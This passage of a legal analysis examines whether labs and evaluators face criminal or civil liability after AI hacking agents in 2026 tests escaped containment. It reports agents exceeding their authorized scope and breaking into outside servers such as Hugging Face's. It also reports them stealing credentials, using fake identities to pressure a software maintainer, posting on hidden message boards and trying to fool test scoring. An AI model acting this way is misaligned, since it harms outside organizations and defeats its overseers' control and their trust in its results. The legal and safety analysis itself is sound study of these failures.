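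The agents had open internet access by design, and accounts of what AISI told them about using it differ slightly. The Chaos Labs blog post *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* describes a prompt that identified which networks were inside and outside the authorized scope. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report acknowledges that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". Both accounts can be true, because a prompt can list permitted targets without explaining how an agent may use the wider internet.

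In some runs, an error in the prompt made the problem worse by leading the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside the intended scope. AISI does not think the error fully explains what happened, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

AISI wrote that it had not anticipated attacks on real people, but two facts weaken that defense. It already used detailed network controls to restrict agents' connections in its other evaluations, but had not yet applied them to its practice networks for hacking. The first unsanctioned action also came four days after OpenAI announced that its agents, some of them running GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked an outside company. AISI did not yet have Anthropic's public account of Mythos 5, and deceiving a project's maintainers is different from breaking into servers. Still, by July 25 an evaluator had good reason to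 reconsider giving such agents open internet access.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report on August 4, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users the agents had contacted. AISI and Anthropic both planned to have METR review their incidents.

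### The three sets of facts side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic, with Irregular's help | AISI |
| Who controlled the environment | OpenAI | Irregular | AISI |
| Internet access | None intended, apart from software packages through Artifactory | None intended, but open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards | No production classifiers, and fewer refusals than usual | No classifiers or usual monitoring, but safety training in place | Developers' cyber classifiers off |
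| Instructions | Use only the specified weakness | This is a simulation without internet access; no limits on where to look | Solve the task; no explicit rules on using the internet |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face on its own systems; OpenAI later on its own network | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts | AISI, through general security monitoring |
| Delay before notice | 9 days from the first breach of Hugging Face's servers | About three months for the earliest incident | At most 10 days from the first action to GitHub's notice |
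| Known harm | Stolen credentials, code and private data; 41 servers affected; other accounts entered | Stolen credentials; access to several hundred rows of data; malicious package run on 15 systems | No lasting harm found; real people deceived or targeted |

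## Whether anyone committed a crime under American law, since July 2026

By early December 2026, no federal charge against a lab or its employees over a stray agent had become public. Hugging Face had reported its intrusion in July, but the FBI had announced no investigation by September 24, when the Associated Press published Eric Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). In mid-October, Jordan Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that there were still no charges.

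Probably nobody committed a federal hacking crime. The CFAA's access offenses require a person who meant to break in, and on the facts known so far, no human at OpenAI, Anthropic or Irregular meant an agent to enter an outsider's system. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, who told a Senate hearing that the long reports on OpenAI's incident "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee." But that replacement adds the intent that was missing from the real events. AISI is part of the British government, so an American case against it would raise questions of foreign immunity before a court reached intent.

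### Treating the model's purpose as the company's

In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* argued that the models had the necessary intent, because the CFAA doesn't require malice and the models were plainly trying to get into Hugging Face. The article drew on *The Phantom Agent*, in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that courts should understand intent by its function in the law, not as a fact about a mind.

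Even if a court accepted that a model can have a purpose, it would still need a reason to hold the company responsible. A company is normally guilty of a crime only through the acts of a person. The Supreme Court established this federal rule in *New York Central* (1909), when it held a railroad criminally liable because its assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favored shippers. The Court reasoned that a corporation can act only through its people. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practicing lawyers, predicts that similar liability for the acts of AI will become more likely as companies let it make decisions. A court would then have to decide whether the AI had acted within its "employment" and for the company's benefit.

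Courts do not yet treat AI agents as legal actors in their own right. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping agent as a tool and looked for a person or company using it. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer with long experience of hacking cases, took a similar view in TechCrunch's *Who’s legally to blame for Anthropic and OpenAI’s autonomous AI hacks?* (2026). He argued that an agent is neither a person nor comparable to an employee, so the victims of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would probably fail to show that a model had intended to hack them.

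If a court did treat an agent like an employee, OpenAI could not rely only on having told its agents to use no other approach. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit held a hotel company guilty even though its purchasing agent had disobeyed instructions. OpenAI's better argument would be that the agents were deceiving it rather than working for its benefit, since METR and Redwood found that most of them were trying to fool the test's scoring.

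Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston mainly argues that models are not employees, so the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' actions does not apply to them. He illustrates the rule with a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. Laurie Voss, a software developer who blogs as seldo, repeats the comparison in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* and adds that OpenAI's agents used forbidden means to pursue the goal they had been given, which puts them somewhere between the two bouncers.

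Prosecutors might instead combine what different people at OpenAI knew. One team had seen forbidden internet access in May, on-call staff had seen agents scanning the internal network in June, and responders learned in July that agents had taken over a server. In the *Bank of New England* case, which concerned unreported cash withdrawals, the court let a jury add up employees' knowledge this way. Under that approach, the company would count as knowing that its agents could break out, but not that they were entering Hugging Face, because apparently nobody at OpenAI knew that until July 20.

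Combining what different employees knew also cannot establish a purpose that none of them had. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove a guilty mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by different employees. A criminal court would have at least as much reason to reject that kind of proof.

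### Crimes committed through someone else

Federal law punishes anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if he did it himself (18 U.S.C. § 2(b)). A similar rule makes a man guilty of theft if he sends a child, whom lawyers call an innocent agent, to fetch a bicycle that he knows belongs to a neighbor. Software fits easily into the child's place, so prosecutors could use the federal rule to answer a lab's argument that no human typed the commands. But they would still have to show that the person behind the act had a guilty mind, as the man who wanted the bicycle did.

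seldo finds this result unacceptable. If he told a bot to make as much money as possible and it robbed a bank, he writes, it could not be right that nobody had committed a crime. The answer seems to depend on what he expected. If the bot had robbed banks before and he started it again because he wanted more money, he caused the robbery willfully. If the robbery surprised him, he did not, though he would commit a crime of his own by knowingly keeping the money. The nearest real case he found is Swiss. An art collective gave a bot $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random goods from illegal online markets, and in 2015 it bought ten ecstasy pills. The police held the bot for three months and then dropped the case.

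mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, a programmer's blog post, makes the opposite argument to most lawyers: the companies did intend the intrusions. Someone who tries to hack one system and ends up in another still has the intent to hack, mortoray argues, and the agents' behavior followed foreseeably from deliberate design choices.

Under the American doctrine of transferred intent, a man who tries to murder one person and kills another instead is guilty of murder. The doctrine does not apply to an evaluator who meant to attack a machine whose owner had agreed, because the evaluator had no criminal intent to transfer. An evaluator who deliberately aimed at one stranger's server and hit another's would have had that intent.

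Proof that the intrusion was foreseeable would not by itself establish that anyone intended it. A jury may infer from the circumstances that someone intended an obvious result, but in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors to presume that people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. Prosecutors would still have to convince the jury that someone at the lab wanted the intrusion, and the needs of the test explain all of the labs' design choices more naturally than such a wish does.

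The law firm behind Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) divides such cases by how far the hacking came from the user's instructions:

- A user tells the agent to hack someone. The agent is then a tool, and the user has the necessary intent.
- A user gives a broad or vague instruction, and the agent breaks in somewhere while carrying it out. The firm would ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough for the user to count as knowingly taking part.
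- The agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated or authorized. Intent is then much harder to prove, assuming there were no similar incidents before.

OpenAI's test seems to belong in the last group, except that agents had escaped before. Anthropic's open-ended prompts resemble the broad instruction, but the company also believed the agent could reach only practice machines. The firm's approach to broad instructions is a reasonable guide to the evidence a prosecutor would want, but it should not become the legal standard, because a jury could then convict someone of an intentional offense for failing to foresee something.

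A lab that only supplied the model would be even harder to charge. An accomplice must want the crime to succeed, and proof that the lab was warned may not be enough to show that. The Justice Department charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated government warnings, then dropped the case four days into the trial. In an evaluation, there is also no intentional crime for the lab to assist.

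### Willful blindness

In *Global-Tech*, a manufacturer bought a rival's deep fryer in Hong Kong, copied it, and asked a lawyer whether the design infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it was a copy. The Supreme Court found enough evidence that the company had deliberately avoided learning about the rival's American patent. But it rejected the lower court's looser test of "deliberate indifference to a known risk".

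Under the stricter test, someone at a lab would have to believe that an agent had very probably entered an outsider's computer, and then do something to avoid finding out. No evidence of that has become public. Alston & Bird suggests that a company could face legal trouble if it uses powerful agents while deliberately avoiding learning how they reach their goals. That is right if someone chose not to ask for fear of the answer, but an ordinary failure to ask is not willful blindness.

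The most suspicious moment came in May, when someone at OpenAI noticed the agents' first message board and shut it down without raising an alarm. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, described the incident in a podcast, Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026), *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*. He mentioned speculation that this person had seen only one agent posting. In his view, staff would react so calmly only if they saw agents trying such things all the time.

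That would be an alarming working culture, but poor evidence of willful blindness. Shutting down the board was an attempt to deal with the problem. People who have grown used to a danger may be careless or reckless about it without believing that an agent is inside someone else's server.

An earlier warning that staff knew about makes it easier to prove what they believed, but it does not prove that they avoided learning more. Investigating a warning improves a company's legal position. After the server crashed on July 4, OpenAI's responders found the takeover and closed the routes they knew about. Restarting without investigating the crash would have looked much worse.

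The missing monitoring is harder to explain than the missing filters, because a filter changes a test's outcome by stopping the agent, while reading a log doesn't affect the agent. A prosecutor could therefore ask why Anthropic ran its tests without the usual monitoring. It would be important evidence if someone had written in an internal message that the reason was fear of what the logs might show. If monitoring was absent because nobody thought a closed practice network needed it, this was at most carelessness.

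Willful blindness also substitutes only for knowledge, not for intent. Suppose a manager sees an agent attacking a server at an unfamiliar address, suspects that it belongs to a real company, and tells the team to continue without checking. He wants the agent to enter that server, so the access is intentional, and his refusal to check can stand in for knowledge that the owner never agreed to the access. If he does not know that the agent is attacking any such server, willful blindness cannot supply the intent to enter it.

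### Recklessness about the test

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, base their case for prosecution on § 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers recklessly caused damage. They write that a prosecutor could argue it was reckless to run a highly capable model with its safeguards disabled, tell it to exploit software flaws, and leave it a route to the internet. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, likewise told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

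The offense also requires intentional access, and a prosecutor would find few acts by OpenAI that might qualify. OpenAI intended its agents to enter the practice machines and use Artifactory, but the machines were its own and Artifactory ran on its own network. The entry into Hugging Face was unauthorized, but no one at OpenAI intended it. The same problem arises with Anthropic's incidents.

Proving damage would also be difficult in some incidents. OpenAI's agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, which arguably impaired its integrity. It would be harder to show damage in the runs where Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database, unless investigators found that the agent had changed or disrupted something.

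Leonard Bailey used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section and helped move the department away from prosecuting good-faith researchers. He told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge "as the statute exists today". Kiran Raj, another former senior Justice Department official, considered it "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies intended the intrusions, and thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the companies.

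OpenAI would face greater legal risk if recklessness were enough for a crime. In May 2026, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several universities published the paper that introduced ExploitGym. According to seldo, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in their tests, but only 120 counted because it had captured the other 90 through weaknesses it was not supposed to use. When the researchers turned OpenAI's usual filters back on, the filters blocked the agent before its first action in 88.2% of runs, and in the rest it never got beyond looking around.

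OpenAI therefore knew two months before the intrusion that agents on this test ignored the assigned method and that its filters would stop them. But those 90 flags came from inside the exercise, and finding a second way into a practice machine is a much smaller step than attacking another company. The escapes in late May and June are better evidence that OpenAI was aware of the relevant risk, at least if the people who restarted the test knew about them.

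Above the Law answered the charge of recklessness by comparing the evaluation to a crash test, where removing the car's brakes does not make the crash a crime. The comparison holds only while the car stays on a closed track. Salib changed the comparison by imagining a car that knows about the test, plots with thousands of other cars to cheat, and goes out to commit crimes.

Past cases under other statutes suggest that juries and prosecutors set a high bar for criminal recklessness in new technology. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, and the jury acquitted the company. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, even though, as seldo notes, Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking. They instead charged the backup driver,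 who had been watching a streaming service.

A California case, *People v. Knoller*, reached the opposite result. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that killed a neighbor. In about 30 earlier incidents, the dogs had threatened people or other dogs or been out of control, and she had ignored advice to muzzle them. The California Supreme Court held that a person who acts with conscious disregard for a danger to life can be guilty of murder. Just Security uses the case to show how specific and repeated the warnings to an AI developer might have to be. Homicide law allows a conviction without a deliberate attack, but the CFAA has no equivalent offense for hacking.

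Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to weaken a safeguard, including who approved it and what containment they relied on. Such a record can show that staff took care, but it can also prove that they knew about a risk, which is part of recklessness. The record therefore helps the company only if staff acted on what they wrote down.

### The comparison with the Morris worm

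In a post on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier compared OpenAI's incident to the Morris worm and asked why prosecutors were not charging the company under the CFAA.

*Morris* would be a strong precedent against an evaluator who deliberately released an agent to break into whatever it could find online, even if the evaluator hoped to leave every system undamaged.

But Morris put his worm on the internet himself, and it went where he meant it to go. He was surprised only by how fast it copied itself. OpenAI's agents went somewhere nobody at OpenAI had meant them to go, and what they did there was worse than intended.

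The Morris case would be a closer comparison if Morris had tested his worm on a few disconnected machines at Cornell and a technician had mistakenly plugged one into the network. The worm could have done the same damage, but prosecutors would have struggled to prove that Morris intentionally accessed anyone else's computer. This is roughly Anthropic's situation. OpenAI's differs because its agents found a way onto the network themselves.

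AISI's test also resembles the worm in that AISI deliberately gave its agents an open internet connection, but it did so to let them download tools. An evaluator would be acting much as Morris did if it opened the connection, told the agent to take a flag from any machine it could reach, and did not care who owned the machine.

Schneier also said that the incident would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He may well be right. The model's origin would affect how much the government wanted to investigate, but prosecutors would still have to prove the same intent.

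### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, about five weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, Executive Order 14409 made illegal hacking with AI a priority for CFAA enforcement. The order also covers the identity fraud and wire fraud statutes, and its enforcement section creates no new offenses, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's explainer *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

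The order could not have created a new federal crime, because only Congress can define one. An order can direct investigators and prosecutors toward certain cases, but it can't change the elements that a jury has to find. Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face liability that "did not exist just a few months ago". The order may, however, have made prosecutors more likely to look at such companies.

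The order's wording also fits accidents poorly. It covers people who "utilize" AI for illegal access, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" that someone then uses for an unlawful purpose. That describes a criminal who sends an agent to steal passwords, but a lab whose agent strays from a test has employed it for something else. The agents in the 2026 incidents used the data mainly to try to pass their tests.

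The problem of intent also arises under the other two statutes, because identity fraud requires a person who acted knowingly, and wire fraud requires a person who intended to cheat someone out of money or property. The use of stolen credentials might still suggest identity fraud, and the fake identities that AISI's agent used to press a software maintainer look more like fraud than hacking.

### Whether the next incident would be easier to prosecute

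By late September, Meta and Google had also disclosed intrusions by their models. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first organization could say it did not know its agent might behave this way. He argued that after a second, third or fourth incident, an intrusion is at least "knowing". Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous agents is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

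Kajunju is right that surprise becomes a weaker defense, but a lab can know that agents sometimes break out without being practically certain that the next test will lead to a break-in. A lab that improves its isolation after an incident may still be taking a serious risk without being practically certain that the isolation will fail.

A lab that repeated a test unchanged could reach that level of certainty. AISI's agents went outside the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If each run independently carried that same risk, the chance that another 122 runs would all stay within the limits would be less than 1 in 30,000. This is only a rough illustration, because real runs are not fully independent and not every action outside the limits is a break-in. Still, a lab that repeated such a test unchanged could hardly deny knowing that some agent would go outside the limits.

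| What the evaluator knows and does | Mental state toward an outsider's computer | Is the access intentional under the CFAA? |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a test on a network it believes is closed | Negligence at most | No |
| Restarts after an escape, having closed the routes it knows about | Possibly recklessness | No |
| Repeats an unchanged test in which agents often broke into outsiders' systems | Knowledge, if another break-in is practically certain | Disputed |
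| Sees an agent inside a stranger's server and lets it continue | Knowledge, and arguably intent | Probably, from that moment |

The unchanged test is a hard case because courts have often treated a person as intending a result he knew was practically certain. But the Senate committee behind the 1986 amendment described intentional conduct as a person's "conscious objective". Even this evaluator would probably prefer the agent to stay inside. The rule of lenity would also help the evaluator. California's § 502 requires only knowledge and covers a person who causes access, so a state prosecutor might have a better case.

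California's civil suit could produce evidence about how much OpenAI knew. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times and missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). A long record of escapes would make it harder for OpenAI to claim that the attack surprised it. For a CFAA charge, though, a single message showing that someone knew an agent was in an outsider's system and let it continue would matter more than the number of escapes.

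Federal officials have shown little interest in prosecuting accidents. In September, FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", but could not punish those who lawfully made something that a criminal later altered. The first remark would exclude the 2026 incidents, in which the labs' own tests went wrong, though the second does not describe them. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised in broader terms to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. Prosecutors generally have until 2031 to bring charges over the incidents.

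Congress may change the law first. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

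The phrase "should have known" would add a negligence standard to a statute from which Congress deliberately excluded careless access in 1986. Every lab that runs hacking evaluations knows that its models can hack, so a developer's guilt would depend almost entirely on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because computer crime laws are supposed to apply to all technologies alike. Even if the bill passes, prosecutors could not apply it to the 2026 incidents, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

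## What the affected organizations could sue for, since July 2026

An affected organization can sue without waiting for a prosecutor, and some civil claims do not require proof that anyone intended the intrusion. Negligence is the most promising of these, but it may not cover the cost of investigating an intrusion that damaged nothing. By early December 2026, no affected organization was publicly known to have sued.

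Other people could sue too. Independent Tribune lists the organization's workers, customers whose data the agent exposed, and shareholders who lost money when the company's value fell. Some of them might sue the hacked company as well as the lab.

### The CFAA claim

A company suing under the CFAA must prove intentional access, as a prosecutor would, but only to the lower civil standard. That helps when the evidence of intent is mixed, but does little when all the known evidence suggests that nobody at the lab wanted the agent to enter. Foley Hoag's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026), a law-firm note published three days after OpenAI's disclosure, made this point about Hugging Face and suggested that a negligence claim might fit better.

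Alston & Bird was more optimistic for claimants and thought that courts in civil cases might look at the mental state and conduct of the organizations that develop, deploy and supervise an agent, without requiring a human to have directed each access. But the firm relied on the trial court's order in Amazon's case against Perplexity, and the Ninth Circuit ruled the other way the following week. Poor supervision is also weak evidence of intent unless it shows what someone wanted.

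The CFAA's bar on negligent-design claims would stop Hugging Face from using the statute to sue JFrog over the flaw in Artifactory, or OpenAI for training a model that was too inclined to cheat. The bar less clearly covers a claim that OpenAI restarted its test too soon, because that claim concerns how the company used its software, but it would still fail for lack of intentional access. A lab could also cite the bar as a sign that Congress did not want the CFAA to cover careless computing in general.

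### Negligence and the duty to strangers

A negligence claim has four elements: a duty of care owed by the defendant to the claimant, a breach of that duty, harm of a kind the law compensates, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. The claimant doesn't need a contract with the defendant. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted when it considered a bill on AI liability.

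In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for holding AI developers liable. Under the general American rule, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care, which can include guarding against someone else's crime. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a case about a man killed by the 2001 anthrax letters, the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory working with anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and misuse.

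An evaluator is more directly connected to the danger than that laboratory was, because it has told its agent to attack something and the harm doesn't depend on a thief. But the agents in the 2026 incidents mostly copied data and took credentials, whereas anthrax kills people. A court could find that evaluators owe strangers some duty but that it does not cover this kind of loss.

The duty might also vary between defendants. Ramakrishnan suggests that many companies other than the developer should perhaps be liable only for gross negligence or recklessness, and that nonprofit safety testers might deserve complete immunity. A commercial partner such as Irregular could argue that it is liable only for gross negligence or recklessness, but courts would have to create that limit.

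### What would count as careless

Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*, later expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under that formula, a defendant is careless for not taking a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the harm (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose checking every route out of a practice network costs $5,000 in staff time. Without the check, there is a 2% chance that an agent will get out through an open route and cause $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $20,000, so a careful evaluator would pay for the check. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but skipping a check looks worse when the check costs much less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

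The unchecked connection in Anthropic and Irregular's tests looks hardest to defend, because checking it would have taken little effort and would not have affected the results. Switching off the filters is easier to defend, since leaving them on would have defeated the purpose of the test. OpenAI's restart on July 7 falls between the two. Waiting would have delayed its research, but the company had just learned that its agents could get past its containment.

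Foley Hoag wrote that disabling the classifiers in a poorly contained environment was beginning to look like a failure to take reasonable care. A month later, OpenAI revealed the earlier escapes, which make the claim stronger. But OpenAI's first disclosure described neither negligence nor a misconfigured test environment, according to a commentary in Lawfare, a legal publication.

Outside security experts were harsher. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* quotes Jake Williams calling the incident a "massive control failure" and reports a similar verdict from Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits. It points out that they were judging with hindsight. A claimant would need an expert to explain what a careful evaluator would have done with the information available in early July.

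OpenAI's internal policies could be better evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI did not follow these policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. If the state proves this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody had thought of the missing precautions or that they were impractical.

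Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to a Lawfare guide to developers' liability. They may treat the violation of a protective statute as conclusive evidence. But to use the CFAA this way, a claimant would have to prove a violation of it, which again raises the problem of intent.

If the technical evidence is incomplete, a claimant can ask the jury to infer carelessness from the event itself. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court could find fault in that case without examining the software. Ramakrishnan wants courts to send a case to the jury whenever a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional civil wrong. The inference is fair in Anthropic's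 incidents, because a network has an open connection only if someone opened it or left it open. It is weaker in OpenAI's, because even a careful evaluator can fail to guard against a previously unknown flaw.

### Causation through an agent

The claimant has to show that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm, not just that the test did. If a lab skipped a check that would have found nothing, the omission did not cause the break-in. Gabriel Weil argues that this requirement makes negligence a poor remedy for harm from AI, because models are so opaque that nobody can show what more testing would have changed.

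Cases over stray evaluations should be easier for claimants than the cases that worry Weil, because claimants can blame the network without having to address the model's inner workings. In Anthropic's incidents, a check would have found the open connection. Both labs have also acknowledged that safeguards missing from their tests would have blocked the intrusions or given early warning. OpenAI can reply that it closed the known routes in July and the agents still found another. The claimant's best response is that the agents could not have found another route if OpenAI had not resumed the test.

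Ramakrishnan also points out that judges often require less proof of causation when carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital told a patient to take double the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The Second Circuit reasoned that an overdose is wrong because it makes such injuries more likely, so when one follows, a judge or jury may infer that the overdose caused it. Similarly, poor containment is careless because it makes attacks on outsiders more likely.

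A lab might argue that the agent's decision to attack a third party broke the connection between the staff's mistake and the harm. An intervening act usually breaks that connection only if it was unforeseeable. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, another influential summary of case law, also rules out the argument when the defendant's conduct was negligent because it risked that act. Evaluators isolate hacking agents to keep them from attacking the wrong computers, so a lab can hardly call such an attack unrelated to its staff's mistake.

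### California's AB 316

California has limited this argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316 applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law covers both a lab that built the model and an evaluation partner that ran it.

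Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the law's prohibition as "narrow but targeted". The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify that a defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was partly at fault.

For example, OpenAI could not avoid liability by arguing that its agents chose to attack Hugging Face on their own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the flaw through which they escaped, or that a careful evaluator would have suffered the same breach. The barred argument is hard to separate from the permitted ones in practice, because evidence that an agent behaved unpredictably is also relevant to foreseeability. A judge would probably have to admit the evidence and tell the jury that the agent's independence is not a defense in itself.

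AB 316 does not make labs strictly liable, so the claimant must still prove a duty, a breach, causation and a loss that the law compensates. A lab can also still deny that it intended the access, because that disputes an element of the claim rather than blaming the AI. AB 316 is a California law, so it does not govern a federal CFAA claim, and a court outside California might apply another state's tort law.

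### Losses that are only financial

The type of loss may be the biggest obstacle to a negligence claim. Under the economic-loss rule, a person generally cannot recover financial losses from a careless stranger unless those losses result from bodily injury or property damage. For example, a bakery whose oven is hit by a truck can claim the cost of repair and the lost sales, but it usually gets nothing if the truck only blocks the street and customers stay away.

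The California Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A huge leak from a gas storage facility drove thousands of people from their homes for months, and nearby businesses lost customers. The court assumed the gas company had been careless but refused to let the businesses recover purely economic losses, because it worried that liability would have no clear limit. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the court had allowed a restaurant to sue a contractor for delaying work on its premises. The court distinguished that case because the work was meant to benefit the restaurant specifically.

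An evaluator's relationship with an organization it has no dealings with is more like the gas company's, so an affected organization would try to show property damage. Hugging Face could cite the code repository that agents altered and the machines it had to rebuild. A company whose data an agent only read would have much less evidence of property damage.

It is unclear whether damage to data counts as damage to property. In a 2000 insurance case, a federal court in Arizona held that physical damage included the loss of computer programming in a power failure. Three years later, a federal appeals court held in an insurance dispute involving America Online that data and software were not tangible property. Neither decision controls a negligence claim, but lawyers would probably cite both.

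Ramakrishnan regards the economic-loss rule as a serious gap. If a famous stock trader carelessly let a talking parrot escape, and a stranger lost money by following its remarks about the market, the stranger would have no claim against the trader. Under existing doctrine, a person defrauded by a careless developer's AI agent would likewise have no claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan proposes a specific duty for developers to take care to prevent their agents from doing things that would be crimes or intentional civil wrongs if a human did them.

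This duty would cover hacking, and it avoids the court's worry about unlimited claims, at least for organizations whose systems an agent enters. Ramakrishnan supports it partly by citing developers' public promises to governments to guard against such behavior. A trial court might still leave such a large change to the state's highest court.

A contract claim could avoid the problem, because contract law compensates financial losses and does not require intent or carelessness. Lowenstein Sandler considers breach of a platform's terms potentially the most immediate claim, and gives AISI's use of GitHub as an example. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so Hugging Face could examine whether the agents' conduct broke an agreement between the companies. But such agreements often cap damages, and the three organizations in Anthropic's incidents had no contract covering the tests.

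### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is the old civil wrong of interfering with someone else's movable property, and courts have applied it to computers since the 1990s. The claimant must show that the defendant intentionally interfered with the property and that the interference caused harm.

*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) limits these claims in California. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six messages criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 employees. He did not breach any security barrier, and the messages did not damage or slow Intel's computers. Intel complained that employees had wasted time reading the messages and trying to block them. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Hamidi because the claimant must show harm to the computer system or its functioning. The majority thought it circular to treat the cost of preventing an alleged injury as the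 injury itself.

An affected organization could distinguish the case because Hamidi used email as intended, while the agents took over machines. It would still have to identify harm to a system. According to Legal IT Insider, Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications and verified that its software supply chain was clean. This claim would therefore depend on the altered repository and the machines that agents controlled.

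The Modal customer may have a better argument. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that the agents used one outside account to relay traffic and another to store data. If this used meaningful capacity, the owner lost some use of its system.

| Type of loss | CFAA, if someone intended the access | Negligence | Trespass to chattels, if someone intended the interference |
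|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing altered or disabled systems | Yes | Probably, if the court treats this as property damage | Probably |
| Staff time spent investigating copied data | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful after *Hamidi* |
| Computing capacity the agent used | Only the cost of responding or of interrupted service | Doubtful without property damage | Yes, if the loss of use was substantial |
| Customers lost after bad publicity | Probably not | Only if the loss results from property damage | Only if the loss results from harm to the system |

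The lab's best defense to a trespass claim is again that it lacked intent. Mistakes may be excused less often in trespass than under the CFAA. An engineer who personally enters the address of a stranger's server, honestly believing it is a practice machine, has still intended to interfere with that server, and the mistake about who owns it is no excuse. In the 2026 incidents, however, the agents chose the servers, so a claimant would have to persuade a court that a general instruction to attack a target covers whatever the agent takes the target to be. That argument is plausible for the company whose name matched Anthropic's fictional target, but less so for Hugging Face.

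### Strict liability for dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts impose this strict liability on "abnormally dangerous" activities. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines these as activities that are not in common use and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

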